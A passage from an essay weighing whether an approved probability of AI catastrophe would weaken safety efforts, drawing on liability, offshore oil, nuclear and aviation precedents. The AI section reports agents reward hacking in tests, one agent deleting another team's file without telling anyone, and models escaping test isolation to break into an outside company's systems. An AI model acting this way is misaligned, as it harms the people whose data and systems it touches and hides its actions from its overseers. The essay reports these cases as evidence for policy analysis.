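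While a lawsuit was active, typically for about seven years, the firm was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device of the type involved in a given year. One likely reason is that a plaintiff may be able to use a new design as evidence that the old one was defective. So although the threat of a lawsuit encourages a firm to develop a safer product, it can also delay that product.

Lawsuits also depend on people finding out about the harm. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA collected 5.8 million reports of device problems in a database that it kept from the public. Galasso and Luo found that public reports made lawsuits more likely but hidden ones did not.

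For drugs, the evidence on safety is even thinner. The Supreme Court declined to give drugs the same protection in Wyeth v. Levine (2009), so there is no equivalent event to study. *Unintended Consequences of Products Liability* (Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues, 2020) found that a greater risk of punitive damages seems to increase drug use in some states and reduce it in others, depending on whether the state caps damages for things like pain and suffering. This doesn't show whether drug companies make safer drugs. RAND's *Economic Effects of Product Liability and Other Litigation* reports no empirical evidence that either the harms critics attribute to drug liability or the benefits supporters claim are widespread.

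### Devices that lost their protection

The best evidence on safety comes from the opposite change, in which firms lost official approval and its legal protection. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied 56 device types that the FDA moved from its middle risk class to its lowest after 1996. The move freed their makers from 510(k) review but meant they could not use that review as a defence in court.

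Hospitalisations linked to these devices fell by 61% to 71% relative to those linked to similar devices whose class didn't change. Deaths seem to have fallen by 40% to 70%, but this estimate is much less certain because there had been only about one death every five years for each type of device. A given type of device also became roughly twice as likely to have at least one new patent that emphasised safety.

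Several comparisons suggest that safety improved because of liability. It improved more at larger firms, as Shavell's model predicts, since they have more to lose in court. When the FDA moved 12 riskier device types from its highest class to the middle one, their makers kept the defence against liability, and serious incidents didn't clearly change. A 2015 deregulation covered devices whose makers had no such defence to lose, and it had no detectable effect on safety.

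If Rogers is right about the cause, approval left these devices riskier than they would otherwise have been, making them a real example of the problem that developer B illustrated. Neither the pollution studies nor the workplace studies could test for this directly. But the FDA removed its review at the same time as the defence, and new firms then entered these markets at a much higher rate, so more competition could also have improved safety. The lack of any effect in 2015 is evidence against the competition explanation, but it comes from only one episode.

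It is also unclear how much protection the 56 types had left to lose. In Medtronic v. Lohr (1996), the Supreme Court had already reasoned that a 510(k) review doesn't impose safety requirements specific to a device, which undermined the defence. Rogers writes that many 510(k) devices still had substantial protection in the 1990s. If most of that protection had gone by the time the FDA deregulated these devices, losing the rest can't explain such a large improvement.

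The number of incidents might also have fallen because firms reported fewer of them or because doctors used the devices less. Rogers considers under-reporting unlikely because the FDA strictly enforces the duty to report serious incidents. For the 15 device types with data on use, dividing incidents by the number of medical procedures gave similar results.

Rogers also measured how the share of reports that were serious changed after deregulation, and the results were less favourable. According to the fitted trend, that share fell only for types of device that had existed for more than about 63 years, and rose for newer types. Rogers suggests that official review is more useful while people are still discovering how a product can fail, so the large fall in hospitalisations may be a poor guide to what would happen with a new technology.

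## What happened where industries set numerical limits on major accidents?

The closest precedents for an approved probability of AI catastrophe come from industries that cap the probability of a major accident. Norwegian oil companies have such caps, and their offshore workers now face about a tenth of the risk that the caps allow. The companies didn't let risk rise to the limit, but the limits don't seem to have made offshore work much safer. The American nuclear regulator has turned down a further safety measure partly because plants already met the government's goals. Airlines kept getting safer under a target that hardly changed, mostly because of work on dangers that the target doesn't cover.

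### Who chose the limits in Norway

In March 1980 the Alexander Kielland, a floating platform that housed oil workers in the North Sea, lost one of its five legs and capsized, killing 123 people. The following year the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate published guidelines with a numerical limit for platform design, as Abrahamsen, Aven and colleagues (2020) recount in *Bruk av risikoakseptkriterier* ("Use of Risk Acceptance Criteria"). The limit applied to a platform's main safety functions, such as keeping the structure standing and an escape route open. The chance of losing these functions had to be below 1 in 10,000 per year for each of nine types of accident, and below 1 in 1,000 per year for all types combined.

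Since 1991 companies have also had to set limits of their own. The current rule comes from Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, which was called the Petroleum Safety Authority until 2024. *§ 9 Acceptance criteria for major accident risk and environmental risk* requires each operator to set upper limits on four risks: harm to its workers, loss of the main safety functions, pollution, and harm to outsiders. Companies choose most of the numbers. The main exception is the design limit of 1 in 10,000, which the state still sets.

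Companies usually express the risk to workers as a fatal accident rate, the number of deaths per 100 million hours spent offshore. Nearly all of them have set the same limits, according to *Bør Petroleumstilsynet endre sine krav til toleransegrenser for risiko* (Vinnem, 2021), a report that a consultant wrote for the regulator on his own initiative. The average rate on an installation has to stay below 10, and most companies allow 20 for the most exposed group. Someone who works two weeks offshore and then has four weeks off spends about 2,900 hours a year there. At a rate of 10, that person would have about a 1 in 3,400 chance of dying in an accident offshore each year.

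The table compares the limit with the actual risk on production installations, where people spent 55.5 million hours in 2020. The last row uses the death rate from *Worldwide improvement in offshore risk levels* (Vinnem, 2023).

| | Deaths per 100 million hours | Deaths per year at 2020 staffing |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' limit for the average worker | 10 | 5.6 |
| Estimated risk, including major accidents | Just over 1 | About 0.6 |
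| Actual deaths over the 20 years to 2021 | 0.17 | About 0.1 |

The estimate is a fairer comparison than the record, because 20 years can easily pass without a rare disaster. It gives a compliance ratio of about 0.1. Vinnem equates the limit with one death every two years, but calculated from the hours in the same report, the limit works out to 5.6 deaths a year. The companies have kept this limit for more than 20 years, during which the death rate has fallen nearly tenfold.

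These figures are evidence against the simplest form of the objection, that firms reduce risk to the limit and then stop. But the limit can't be what keeps the risk this low, because it allows ten times as much.

### Analyses that confirmed the obvious

In *Risk Assessment*, a set of Norwegian teaching slides, Haugen and Rausand write that the level where we stop reducing risk "is defined by an acceptance criterion". Under Havtil's guidance, however, an operator must always consider reducing risk further, even if an analysis shows that the risk is within the operator's limits. In practice, the limits have received most of the attention.

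Abrahamsen and colleagues describe how this happens. A company that plans a platform orders a quantitative risk analysis, which models how leaks, fires and explosions could start, how likely they are and what they would do. The models need detailed design information, which comes late. One firm does the analysis while another designs the platform, and then both the engineering contractor and the oil company have to approve the results. By then, the engineers may already have made the important decisions. The analysts can only confirm that the design is within the limits, and the limits for workers are so generous that it almost always is.

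A working group at the oil companies' association, Norsk olje og gass (2015), also found that risk analyses mostly served to verify a design and often came too late to influence it. For familiar kinds of platform, the group wanted to drop the detailed probability calculations and the check against preset limits. It thought analysts should spend the time on what could go wrong and how well the platform would withstand it.

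It isn't clear how much of this the limits caused. Slow models and a poor division of labour would delay an analysis even without a limit to check it against. Haugen (2021) observed that many of the weaknesses Abrahamsen and colleagues found concern risk management in general and not necessarily the criteria.

The state's own design limit has had more influence. Safety engineers don't know in advance whether a later explosion analysis will put the platform above 1 in 10,000, so they argue for a sturdier design to leave a safety margin. The limit helps them resist colleagues who want to save money on construction. Abrahamsen and colleagues, who are mostly critical of numerical limits, accept that this one indirectly leads to safer choices.

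### What the regulator's reviews found

The regulator had commissioned the work by Abrahamsen and colleagues because it doubted that the limits were working. Norwegian law requires both a minimum level of safety and continued improvement beyond it. The consultants concluded that numerical limits generally don't stimulate improvement beyond the minimum. Ersdal repeated this conclusion in 2023 in a presentation for the regulator, *The regulation of the future without risk acceptance criteria*.

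The consultants argue mainly that a weak limit is the right choice for a business. A company has to meet its limit whatever the cost, and it can't foresee everything a future project will require. A strict limit may therefore force it to reject a design it would otherwise consider the best overall, while a weak one leaves it free to weigh safety against other aims in each case. The consultants found few or no examples of operators tightening their limits over time, and they question whether doing so would be rational.

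Their more serious claim is that weak limits can lead companies to give risk less attention, because meeting the limit becomes the main aim. A company with a fixed safety budget might also cut more useful measures to pay for whatever the limit requires. Either effect could leave risk higher than it would be without a limit. But the evidence for this is professional experience and theory, since Norway has no comparable group of platforms without limits. Haugen thought facts about whether the system works were hard to find, which leaves people relying largely on assumptions about cause and effect.

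Some of the consultants had also argued for the ideas they were assessing. Aven and Vinnem (2005), in *On the use of risk acceptance criteria*, had already proposed managing offshore risk without preset limits. They expected companies to do better by looking for cost-effective measures, broadly defined, an approach closer to the British ALARP duty.

Abrahamsen and Aven (2012) argued in *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities* that if there are to be limits, the government should set them. They used expected utility theory, which ranks options by how good or bad each outcome would be, weighted by its probability. An accident usually harms society more than it harms the company, so limits that companies write won't generally serve society. In the earlier worked example, the hypothetical developer would stop reducing risk at 0.29% a year if left alone. It would have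 no reason to set itself a stricter limit than that, and it might choose a looser one to keep its options open.

Vinnem has since turned against abolishing the limits. Vinnem thinks the idea made sense when a few large companies ran the Norwegian fields and were willing to pay extra for safety. From 2005, a refund scheme for exploration costs attracted many smaller companies, and after oil prices collapsed in 2014, the whole industry concentrated on cutting costs. Vinnem thinks a "good enough" attitude has gradually replaced continuous improvement. The 2021 report therefore recommends that the state decide how strict the companies' limits must be. Vinnem and the consultants do agree that the duty to keep reducing risk below the limits has worked poorly in Norway.

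The regulator, Havtil, doesn't seem to have settled the argument. Aven, Metcalfe and colleagues compared four options for the regulator in *Risikoakseptkriterier* (2023), ranging from no required limits to state-approved limits that tighten over time. In *A practical approach to the use of risk acceptance criteria*, Havtil describes all four as having advantages and disadvantages, and promises further work on the requirements.

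### Did offshore work become safer?

Thirteen people died on Norwegian production installations in the 20 years before 2001, and two in the 20 years after. The last major accident to kill anyone on a Norwegian installation was in 1985, when gas from a well exploded on the drilling rig West Vanguard, killing one person. Helicopters remain dangerous, and crashes in 1997 and 2016 killed a total of 25 people.

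The number of deaths is a poor measure of the current risk of a disaster, because disasters are rare. The regulator therefore also counts precursors, such as gas leaks and ships on a collision course, that could turn into a major accident if several safeguards failed. The number of precursors fell clearly between 2005 and 2013, then stayed at roughly three a month until 2021. The rate of serious injuries was also nearly constant from 2011 to 2021. This fits the view that companies well within their limits felt little pressure to improve, but it could also mean that they had already made the easier improvements.

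The earlier progress probably didn't depend on Norway's limits. Among members of the International Association of Oil & Gas Producers worldwide, the offshore death rate from ordinary workplace accidents fell from 3.0 per 100 million hours in 2004 to 0.31 in 2021. Vinnem writes that no other industrialised country requires offshore companies to set risk limits as explicitly as Norway does. Britain, which combines an official upper limit with ALARP, had its last fatal major accident on an offshore installation in 1989.

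In a later presentation, Vinnem pointed out that neither of the first two reviews had asked which measures produced Norway's good results. They may include technical rules that apply even if a company calculates that its risk is low. For example, Norwegian platforms must have lifeboats that can drop straight into the sea and powerful firefighting systems.

The generous limits may matter more for new kinds of platform. Companies have begun to install small platforms that have very few safety systems and no permanent crew, only workers who visit a few times a year. They seem to consider a higher hourly risk tolerable because each visit is short. Vinnem objects that a maintenance crew could travel from one such platform to the next and face the higher risk all the time. If so, companies would be letting risk rise closer to their limits. But keeping people off platforms also prevents accidents,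 so total deaths might still fall.

### Does it matter that the companies set the limits?

In AI, the closest match to the Norwegian companies' limits is the safety frameworks that developers write for themselves. In both cases, a company that wants flexibility has an obvious reason to choose a lenient standard. A government-approved limit could be stricter, and Norway's own design limit suggests that this could make a difference. According to Vinnem, the design limit has for many years been the most demanding one for new platforms, because the companies' limits were so loose.

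But the design limit is still 1 in 10,000, the figure the state introduced in 1981. Abrahamsen and colleagues expect governments to face much the same problem as companies. A government that can't foresee what an ambitious limit would require has to settle for a fairly weak one that achieves little. This is a reasonable worry about AI, where nobody knows how much it would cost to reach a given probability of catastrophe. It is a weaker argument against having any official limit, because a government can start with a cautious figure and tighten it as it learns more.

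Government approval could also do harm that a company's own limit wouldn't, by giving firms something like a compliance defence. A Norwegian operator that set its own limit can hardly defend itself after a disaster by saying it met that limit. The Norwegian evidence therefore can't rule out that official approval would make developers less careful.

### American nuclear power after Three Mile Island

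In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, known as the Kemeny Commission, wanted strict government standards but warned that "merely meeting the requirements of a government regulation does not guarantee safety". It said the industry would have to set and police higher standards of its own. It also recommended that every company have a separate safety group reporting to senior managers, and that plants share what they learned from operating experience.

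It also pointed out that electricity companies might put off safety measures if they weren't sure they could recover the cost from their customers, because state agencies decided what they could charge.

This was a warning against doing only what the rules required, but the rules of the time mainly prescribed equipment and procedures. A plant could comply with all of them and still be vulnerable to a sequence of failures that regulators had not anticipated. A limit on the total probability of an accident would in principle cover that sequence, if the analysts thought of it.

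The industry had already begun to create the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experts to inspect each plant about every two years and grades the results. The grades are confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants compare, and the industry's mutual insurer takes the grades into account. Companies had good reason to care about each other's plants, since another accident anywhere could have turned the public against the whole industry. But peer pressure didn't always work quickly. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the government shut it down in 1987 after learning that operators were sleeping on duty.

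American reactors did become more reliable. In 1980 a typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year because something had gone wrong, and by the late 1990s this happened less than once a year. With fewer sudden shutdowns, safety systems are needed less often and plants have more electricity to sell. Average output rose from under 60% of capacity in 1980 to about 90% in the early 2000s. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from changes that both reduced risk and paid for themselves.

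### When the regulator stops

In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted numerical safety goals. For people living close to a plant, the risk of being killed soon after a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of dying in all other accidents. For people in a wider area around it, the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of their cancer risk from all other causes. An American then had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the first goal was equivalent to a yearly risk of about 1 in 2 million.

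The NRC's staff turned these goals into a simpler benchmark, a yearly chance of no more than 1 in 10,000 that a reactor's core is seriously damaged. If 100 reactors were exactly at that level, one core would be seriously damaged per century on average. The goals guide the NRC's decisions but aren't conditions of each plant's licence.

Another rule, the backfit rule, limits what the NRC can require of plants that already have a licence. A new requirement must substantially increase safety, and the benefit must justify the cost. Measures necessary for "adequate protection" of the public are exempt, and the NRC must require them regardless of cost. The industry wanted such a rule because it had faced many new requirements after Three Mile Island, some of them expensive and of doubtful value. The NRC tightened the rule in 1985 and revised it in 1988 after losing a court case.

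The safety goals and the backfit rule together can stop a regulator from requiring further risk reduction. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the NRC considered requiring plants to move used fuel out of crowded cooling pools sooner. If a pool lost its water, the fuel could catch fire and contaminate a large area. In 2013, the staff's main estimates showed costs exceeding benefits. Under some more pessimistic assumptions, the benefits exceeded the costs, but the staff still advised against the requirement, partly because the risk was already far below the safety goals. The NRC agreed in 2014.

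The decision may have been right, given the main estimates. But the goals cover early deaths and cancers near the plant, while much of the harm from a pool fire would come from evacuating people and abandoning land. A plant can easily meet the goals and still pose a large risk of these other harms. A government that approved an acceptable probability of deaths from AI could likewise have a reason to neglect other serious harms.

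This is the clearest example of an approved level discouraging a further safety measure, although it discouraged the regulator from requiring more and companies remained free to do more. OSHA had similar difficulty replacing its old exposure limits because it too had to justify each new demand. For AI, the terms on which a government can later tighten an approved level may matter as much as the level itself.

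### Dutch limits and the British duty

Governments also limit the risk that chemical plants and fuel depots pose to people who live nearby. In the Netherlands, nobody may build new homes where a person who was always there would have more than a 1 in a million chance per year of being killed by an accident at such a site. The government made this limit binding in 2004, four years after a fireworks depot exploded in Enschede and killed 23 people. For accidents that kill many people at once, Dutch officials have used the same steep scale as the country's nuclear regulator. For these sites, however, the scale was a guideline, and local authorities could exceed it if they gave reasons.

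Britain also uses numbers when it advises councils on building near hazardous sites, but the site's operator has a separate duty to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable. The Dutch risk researcher Ben Ale compared the Dutch and British systems in *Tolerable or Acceptable* (2005) and linked the difference partly to legal tradition. Dutch law tends to define in advance what a company must do, so one that meets the limit has largely done its duty. In Britain, a court can decide after an accident that the company should reasonably have done more.

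The Dutch limit has still led companies to develop safer equipment where complying was expensive. Many filling stations that sold liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) were too close to homes. In 2005 the LPG industry agreed to fit its road tankers with heat-resistant coatings and to use better hoses, which was cheaper than closing the stations or moving the homes. These measures made existing homes near the stations safer, but they also let the government shorten the required distance between stations and homes. Some of the benefit therefore went to people who wanted to build closer, and the permitted risk at the new boundary was the same as before.

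The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* found large differences in how seven EU countries judged the risks of major accidents. Germany, for instance, didn't assess the frequency of accidents at all. Major accidents are too rare for a comparison of accident records to show which country's plants are safer, since a country can go decades without one. The countries also differ in how many plants they have and how many people live nearby.

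### One in a billion

Aviation regulators derived their target of one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic system failure from the accident record. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible system failures that could each cause a catastrophe, so they divided one in 10 million by 100 to get one in a billion for each.

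If airliners only just met this target, they would crash much more often than they do now. Suppose the world's airliners fly 80 million hours a year and each has 100 possible catastrophic failures. If each failure occurred once in a billion hours, there would be eight crashes a year. In most recent years, airliners have had fewer than eight fatal accidents from all causes combined.

Flying has kept getting safer for decades. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), estimated that a passenger's risk of death per boarding fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Most of the danger came from crew mistakes, bad weather, collisions and flights into mountains, which the target did not cover. Airlines and regulators reduced these risks with better training, instruments that warn pilots about terrain and other aircraft, and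 systems for reporting mistakes without fear of punishment. After a crash, investigators publish the causes, and regulators can order changes to aircraft already in service.

Airlines also have a strong commercial reason to prevent crashes, because the people who die are mostly their own passengers and crew. The one-in-a-billion target doesn't weaken this incentive, because an airline can't excuse a crash by showing that the aircraft's design met it. The Boeing 737 MAX met the certification requirements on paper, but Boeing had underestimated how dangerous a fault in one control system could be. After two crashes killed 346 people, regulators grounded the aircraft for more than a year and a half, and Boeing lost billions of dollars.

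Aviation therefore shows that an industry can keep improving safety for decades with a fixed numerical target in place. But that target applies to each type of system failure and has never set an acceptable total number of deaths. An approved probability of AI catastrophe would cover the total risk, including the kinds of danger that others had to reduce in aviation because the target didn't cover them.

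## Do frontier AI developers have reasons to go below an approved level?

Frontier developers share most of the motives that led paper mills, carmakers and oil companies to do better than their limits, but several of these motives are weaker for catastrophic risk than for everyday faults. Unlike paper mills, developers are also tempted to use safety improvements to release more capable models, and the extra danger may bring their risk back up to the approved level. No government has approved a level yet, so the evidence comes from what developers did without one, mostly in 2026.

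### Safety work that also improves the product

Work to stop AI agents from cheating may have two benefits, just as one process at paper mills reduced two pollutants. Agents are models that carry out tasks on their own. Some find shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the job properly, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and it didn't report the deletion.

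Customers don't want to pay for agents that overstep boundaries, and the same habit could do far more damage elsewhere. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a cybersecurity test in which the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it. A developer that trains its agents to respect boundaries may therefore please its customers and reduce the risk of catastrophe at once. Developers certainly hear complaints about misbehaving agents. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports, although nobody has verified them and the site rates only 3.4% as severe.

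Other safety work does less for customers. A model that refuses to help make a chemical weapon is no more useful to an honest chemist, and it is less useful if it also refuses harmless questions. Protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is partly in the company's commercial interest, because a thief could copy its product as well as misuse the model.

The security startup Gray Swan tests both kinds of safety. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes these results for three models from November. The first column of figures shows the share of runs in which the agent cheated, and the other two show how often a single attempt to get forbidden help with weapons succeeded.

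| Model | Cheated on ordinary tasks | Chemical safeguards failed | Biological safeguards failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Neon's rate is ten times Astra's for cheating, but only four times for chemical weapons and twice for biological ones. We would expect this pattern if the better developer works hardest on the kinds of safety that customers notice, but three models from two companies are far too few to establish that it does.

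The spread is much wider across all 20 models in the cheating test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. So the commercial motive isn't strong enough to stop companies from selling agents that cheat more than half the time in such tests. The gap between Google's own models is almost as wide as the gap between any two companies, so it's risky to use these rates to rank how much each company cares about safety.

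OpenAI had the best results in Gray Swan's test, but its models did worse than Anthropic's in an earlier one. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models from the two companies on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026, and all five cheated, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. A Chinese news report, 茄子's *最新安全评估报告* (2026), gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Both Anthropic models cheated less often than all three OpenAI models. OpenAI may have worked harder on the problem after the Hugging Face incident, but the results can't show that because the tests and the models were both different.

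### Customers, the public and staff

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks reputation has a strong effect on developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. After a few had done so, the other companies "almost without fail" became much more interested in that practice. He reports that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

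This account comes from someone with an interest in its being true, but one recent case fits it. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar arrangement with four outside organisations. However, a White House accord had urged the whole industry to take such steps, so OpenAI may have been responding to the government.

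Investors didn't seem to mind when Anthropic announced a training delay on 30 November. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to Reuters (cited in Parekh 2026, *AI*). This is weak evidence, because share prices move for many reasons and Amodei announced several other things at the same time.

AI researchers have more influence over their employers than most workers do, because they are scarce and a rival will usually hire them. At a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a joint pause with rival companies. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) links this discussion to resignations, public warnings from former researchers and disclosures about agents escaping their test environments.

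But many employees don't think their influence is enough. In July, staff at frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that now has 1,386 signatures. It asks the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. The signatories say that each company faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Employees can more easily push a company towards safety measures that barely affect its competitive position, such as outside evaluators, than towards a long pause.

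An approved level could weaken pressure from employees to reduce risk, because a manager could tell a worried engineer that the government considers the risk acceptable. It could also strengthen that pressure, because an employee who discovered that the risk was above the approved level would have a specific breach to report instead of a general worry.

### Liability and large losses

Some frontier developers are much richer than most of the firms in the earlier evidence, so liability can lead them to reduce risk further. In the earlier worked example, liability alone led a developer with $100 billion to reduce its yearly risk to 0.29%. If the same developer had $1 trillion to lose, it would reduce the risk to 0.029%. If the approved level were 0.1%, liability alone would lead any developer worth more than about $290 billion to go below it.

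A compliance defence would therefore do more harm when the developer is rich. With a limit of 0.1%, it would make no difference to the $100 billion company, but the $1 trillion company would let its risk more than triple, from 0.029% to 0.1%.

Even a trillion-dollar company can lose no more than it is worth, so it has too little financial reason to prevent a catastrophe that would do far more damage than that. If the damage were $10 trillion instead of the example's $1 trillion, the best level of risk for society would be about 0.0014%, but the trillion-dollar developer would still stop at 0.029%. And if a catastrophe destroyed the courts, nobody could sue the developer, although its owners would have other reasons to want to avoid it.

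Liability works better for smaller incidents, where the victim can identify the culprit and the culprit can pay. Some of the precautions against those incidents, such as containing models during tests, should also make a catastrophe less likely.

### Expecting stricter rules

Developers expect stricter rules, and some are asking for them. OpenAI wants governments to start with rules that most parties can agree on and strengthen them as models become more capable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas.

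An AI developer has less reason to act before a new rule arrives than a factory owner with long-lived equipment, because the developer replaces its models every few months and can often wait for the rule before changing how it trains the next one. Acting early makes more sense for things that take a long time to build, such as data centres secure enough to stop a foreign government from stealing the model weights.

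A developer may also move early to influence the rule. Anthropic is trying a shorter version of the waiting period that Amodei wants the law to require. In the model by Lutz and colleagues, a firm that moves first gets the government to adopt a weaker standard, but Amodei is asking for one stricter than Anthropic's own practice.

### Spending safety gains on capability

A paper mill makes much the same paper from year to year, so a better treatment plant usually lowers its discharges. An AI developer's next model, however, may be dangerous in ways its last one wasn't. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra, a new model, was the company's first to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in its safety policy. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI needed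 much stronger safeguards just to keep the risk from rising.

Suppose each new generation of models triples the risk if the safeguards stay the same, and the approved level is 0.1% a year. A developer whose current model is at 0.03% can release the next one at 0.09% without any new safety work. A developer at 0.09% would have to improve its safeguards first. A developer that plans ahead therefore has a reason to go well below the approved level, but only to leave room for the added risk of later models. A regulator that looked at a single model might mistake this for lasting overcompliance.

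The gap won't last long if progress is fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR estimated Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. If a generation that used to take a year now takes six months, the developer in this example has to cut the risk by two-thirds every six months to stay at the same level.

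A simple model shows how much of a safety improvement a developer might spend in this way. Let c be capability, and let the yearly risk of catastrophe be ac, where a falls as safety methods improve. Suppose every doubling of capability brings in the same extra profit, and a catastrophe would cost the developer L. The developer then chooses c to maximise

V ln c − acL

The developer's best choice is c = V/(aL), so the risk, ac, is V/L. This doesn't depend on a, the risk per unit of capability, so better safety methods don't change it. If researchers halve the risk at every level of capability, the developer doubles capability and the risk stays the same.

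For example, suppose each doubling of capability is worth $1 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost the developer $50 billion. With no limit, the developer would accept a yearly risk of 2.9%. An approved level of 0.1% would force it to release a much less capable model. It would then use every later improvement in safety to increase capability, so its risk would stay at 0.1%, about a thirtieth of what it would have been without the limit.

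Better safety methods can even increase risk. If profit grows with the square root of capability, halving the risk at each level of capability leads the developer to quadruple capability, which doubles the total risk. An approved level would prevent that increase. If the market for capability is close to saturated, the developer uses more of the improvement to reduce risk. *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) studies this trade-off between safety and performance among competing developers, and warns that extra performance can offset the benefits of safety research.

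Society may gain when a developer uses some of a safety improvement to make its model more capable instead of reducing risk. A more capable model might help find new medicines, just as safer gas tankers in the Netherlands allowed more homes to be built near filling stations. But the developer weighs its own profit against its own losses, so it will usually use more of the improvement for capability than would be best for everyone else.

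### Racing

Competition can make developers accept more risk even if they all fear a catastrophe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) shows this with a model in which several teams race to build a powerful AI first. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

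A team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e measures how much the teams dislike one another's success. A team with no rivals would choose perfect safety because it would have no reason to hurry.

Now suppose the leader is ahead of its closest rival by Δ, and both know it. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Overtaking gives the rival an expected payoff of just under s − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s, so the rival will want to overtake if s − Δ is larger. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore Δ/e. If the lead is 0.3 and each team cares only about winning (e = 1), the leader chooses 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If e is 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%.

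Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger increases with more teams, more enmity, and more knowledge of one another's capabilities. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager concluded in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that such knowledge may reduce the danger if teams learn that they are far apart, but increase it if they learn that the race is close.

Neither result covers an approved level, but one is easy to add to the 2016 model. Suppose the government approves a 40% chance of disaster, which means that every team must choose a safety level of at least 0.6. (The probabilities in this model are very high because the teams risk everything on a single race.) The rival can't go below 0.6, so the leader can choose 0.6 plus its whole lead and still win. With e = 1, the results are:

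| Leader's advantage | Chance of disaster with no limit | Chance with a 40% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 70% | 10% |
| 0.10 | 90% | 30% |
| 0.02 | 98% | 38% |

The limit helps in every case, and the leading developer always keeps its risk below the limit, though only slightly below in a close race. Frontier AI looks like a close race, since Amodei writes that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

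The result depends on the limit binding everyone. If it bound only a leader with an advantage of 0.4, the rival could win with a safety level just below 0.2, and the chance of disaster would rise from 60% to 80%. An approved level could therefore make things worse by letting a less careful foreign competitor win, even if it didn't weaken anybody's liability or conscience. In this model, the same one-sided limit reduces the danger when the lead is small, because the rival can overtake without giving up as much safety.

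### Do leaders who fear catastrophe need a rule?

Several people who run frontier companies have warned that AI could cause a catastrophe. They and their families would be among the victims, which gives them a reason to be careful even without a law. But that reason may not be enough, since every team in the racing model is afraid of disaster and most take large risks anyway.

Amodei writes that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. RogerDearnaley defended this position in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). In the commenter's hypothetical, a developer sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds the technology itself but only 60% if a rival does, so stopping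 alone would be a mistake.

The argument depends on how rivals would react. Suppose that if the developer stopped, everybody might slow down, which would raise the probability of a good outcome to 95%. Stopping would be the better choice only if the chance of that slowdown were above 57%. A leader who is frightened, sincere and well informed could therefore still build something with a 20% chance of catastrophe. A rule that also bound rivals would remove much of the reason to go ahead.

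Leaders' risk estimates also give some idea of whether an approved level would be laxer than the one they would have chosen. The commenter RogerDearnaley says Amodei puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 15% to 25%. Another commenter guesses that Amodei would put it below 1% if Anthropic reached superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) first. Both figures are commenters' impressions, and the higher one is for AI in general rather than one company's model. But even a developer that accepted a 0.5% risk would have to become much safer to meet a limit like those for nuclear plants.

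### The pauses and delays of 2026

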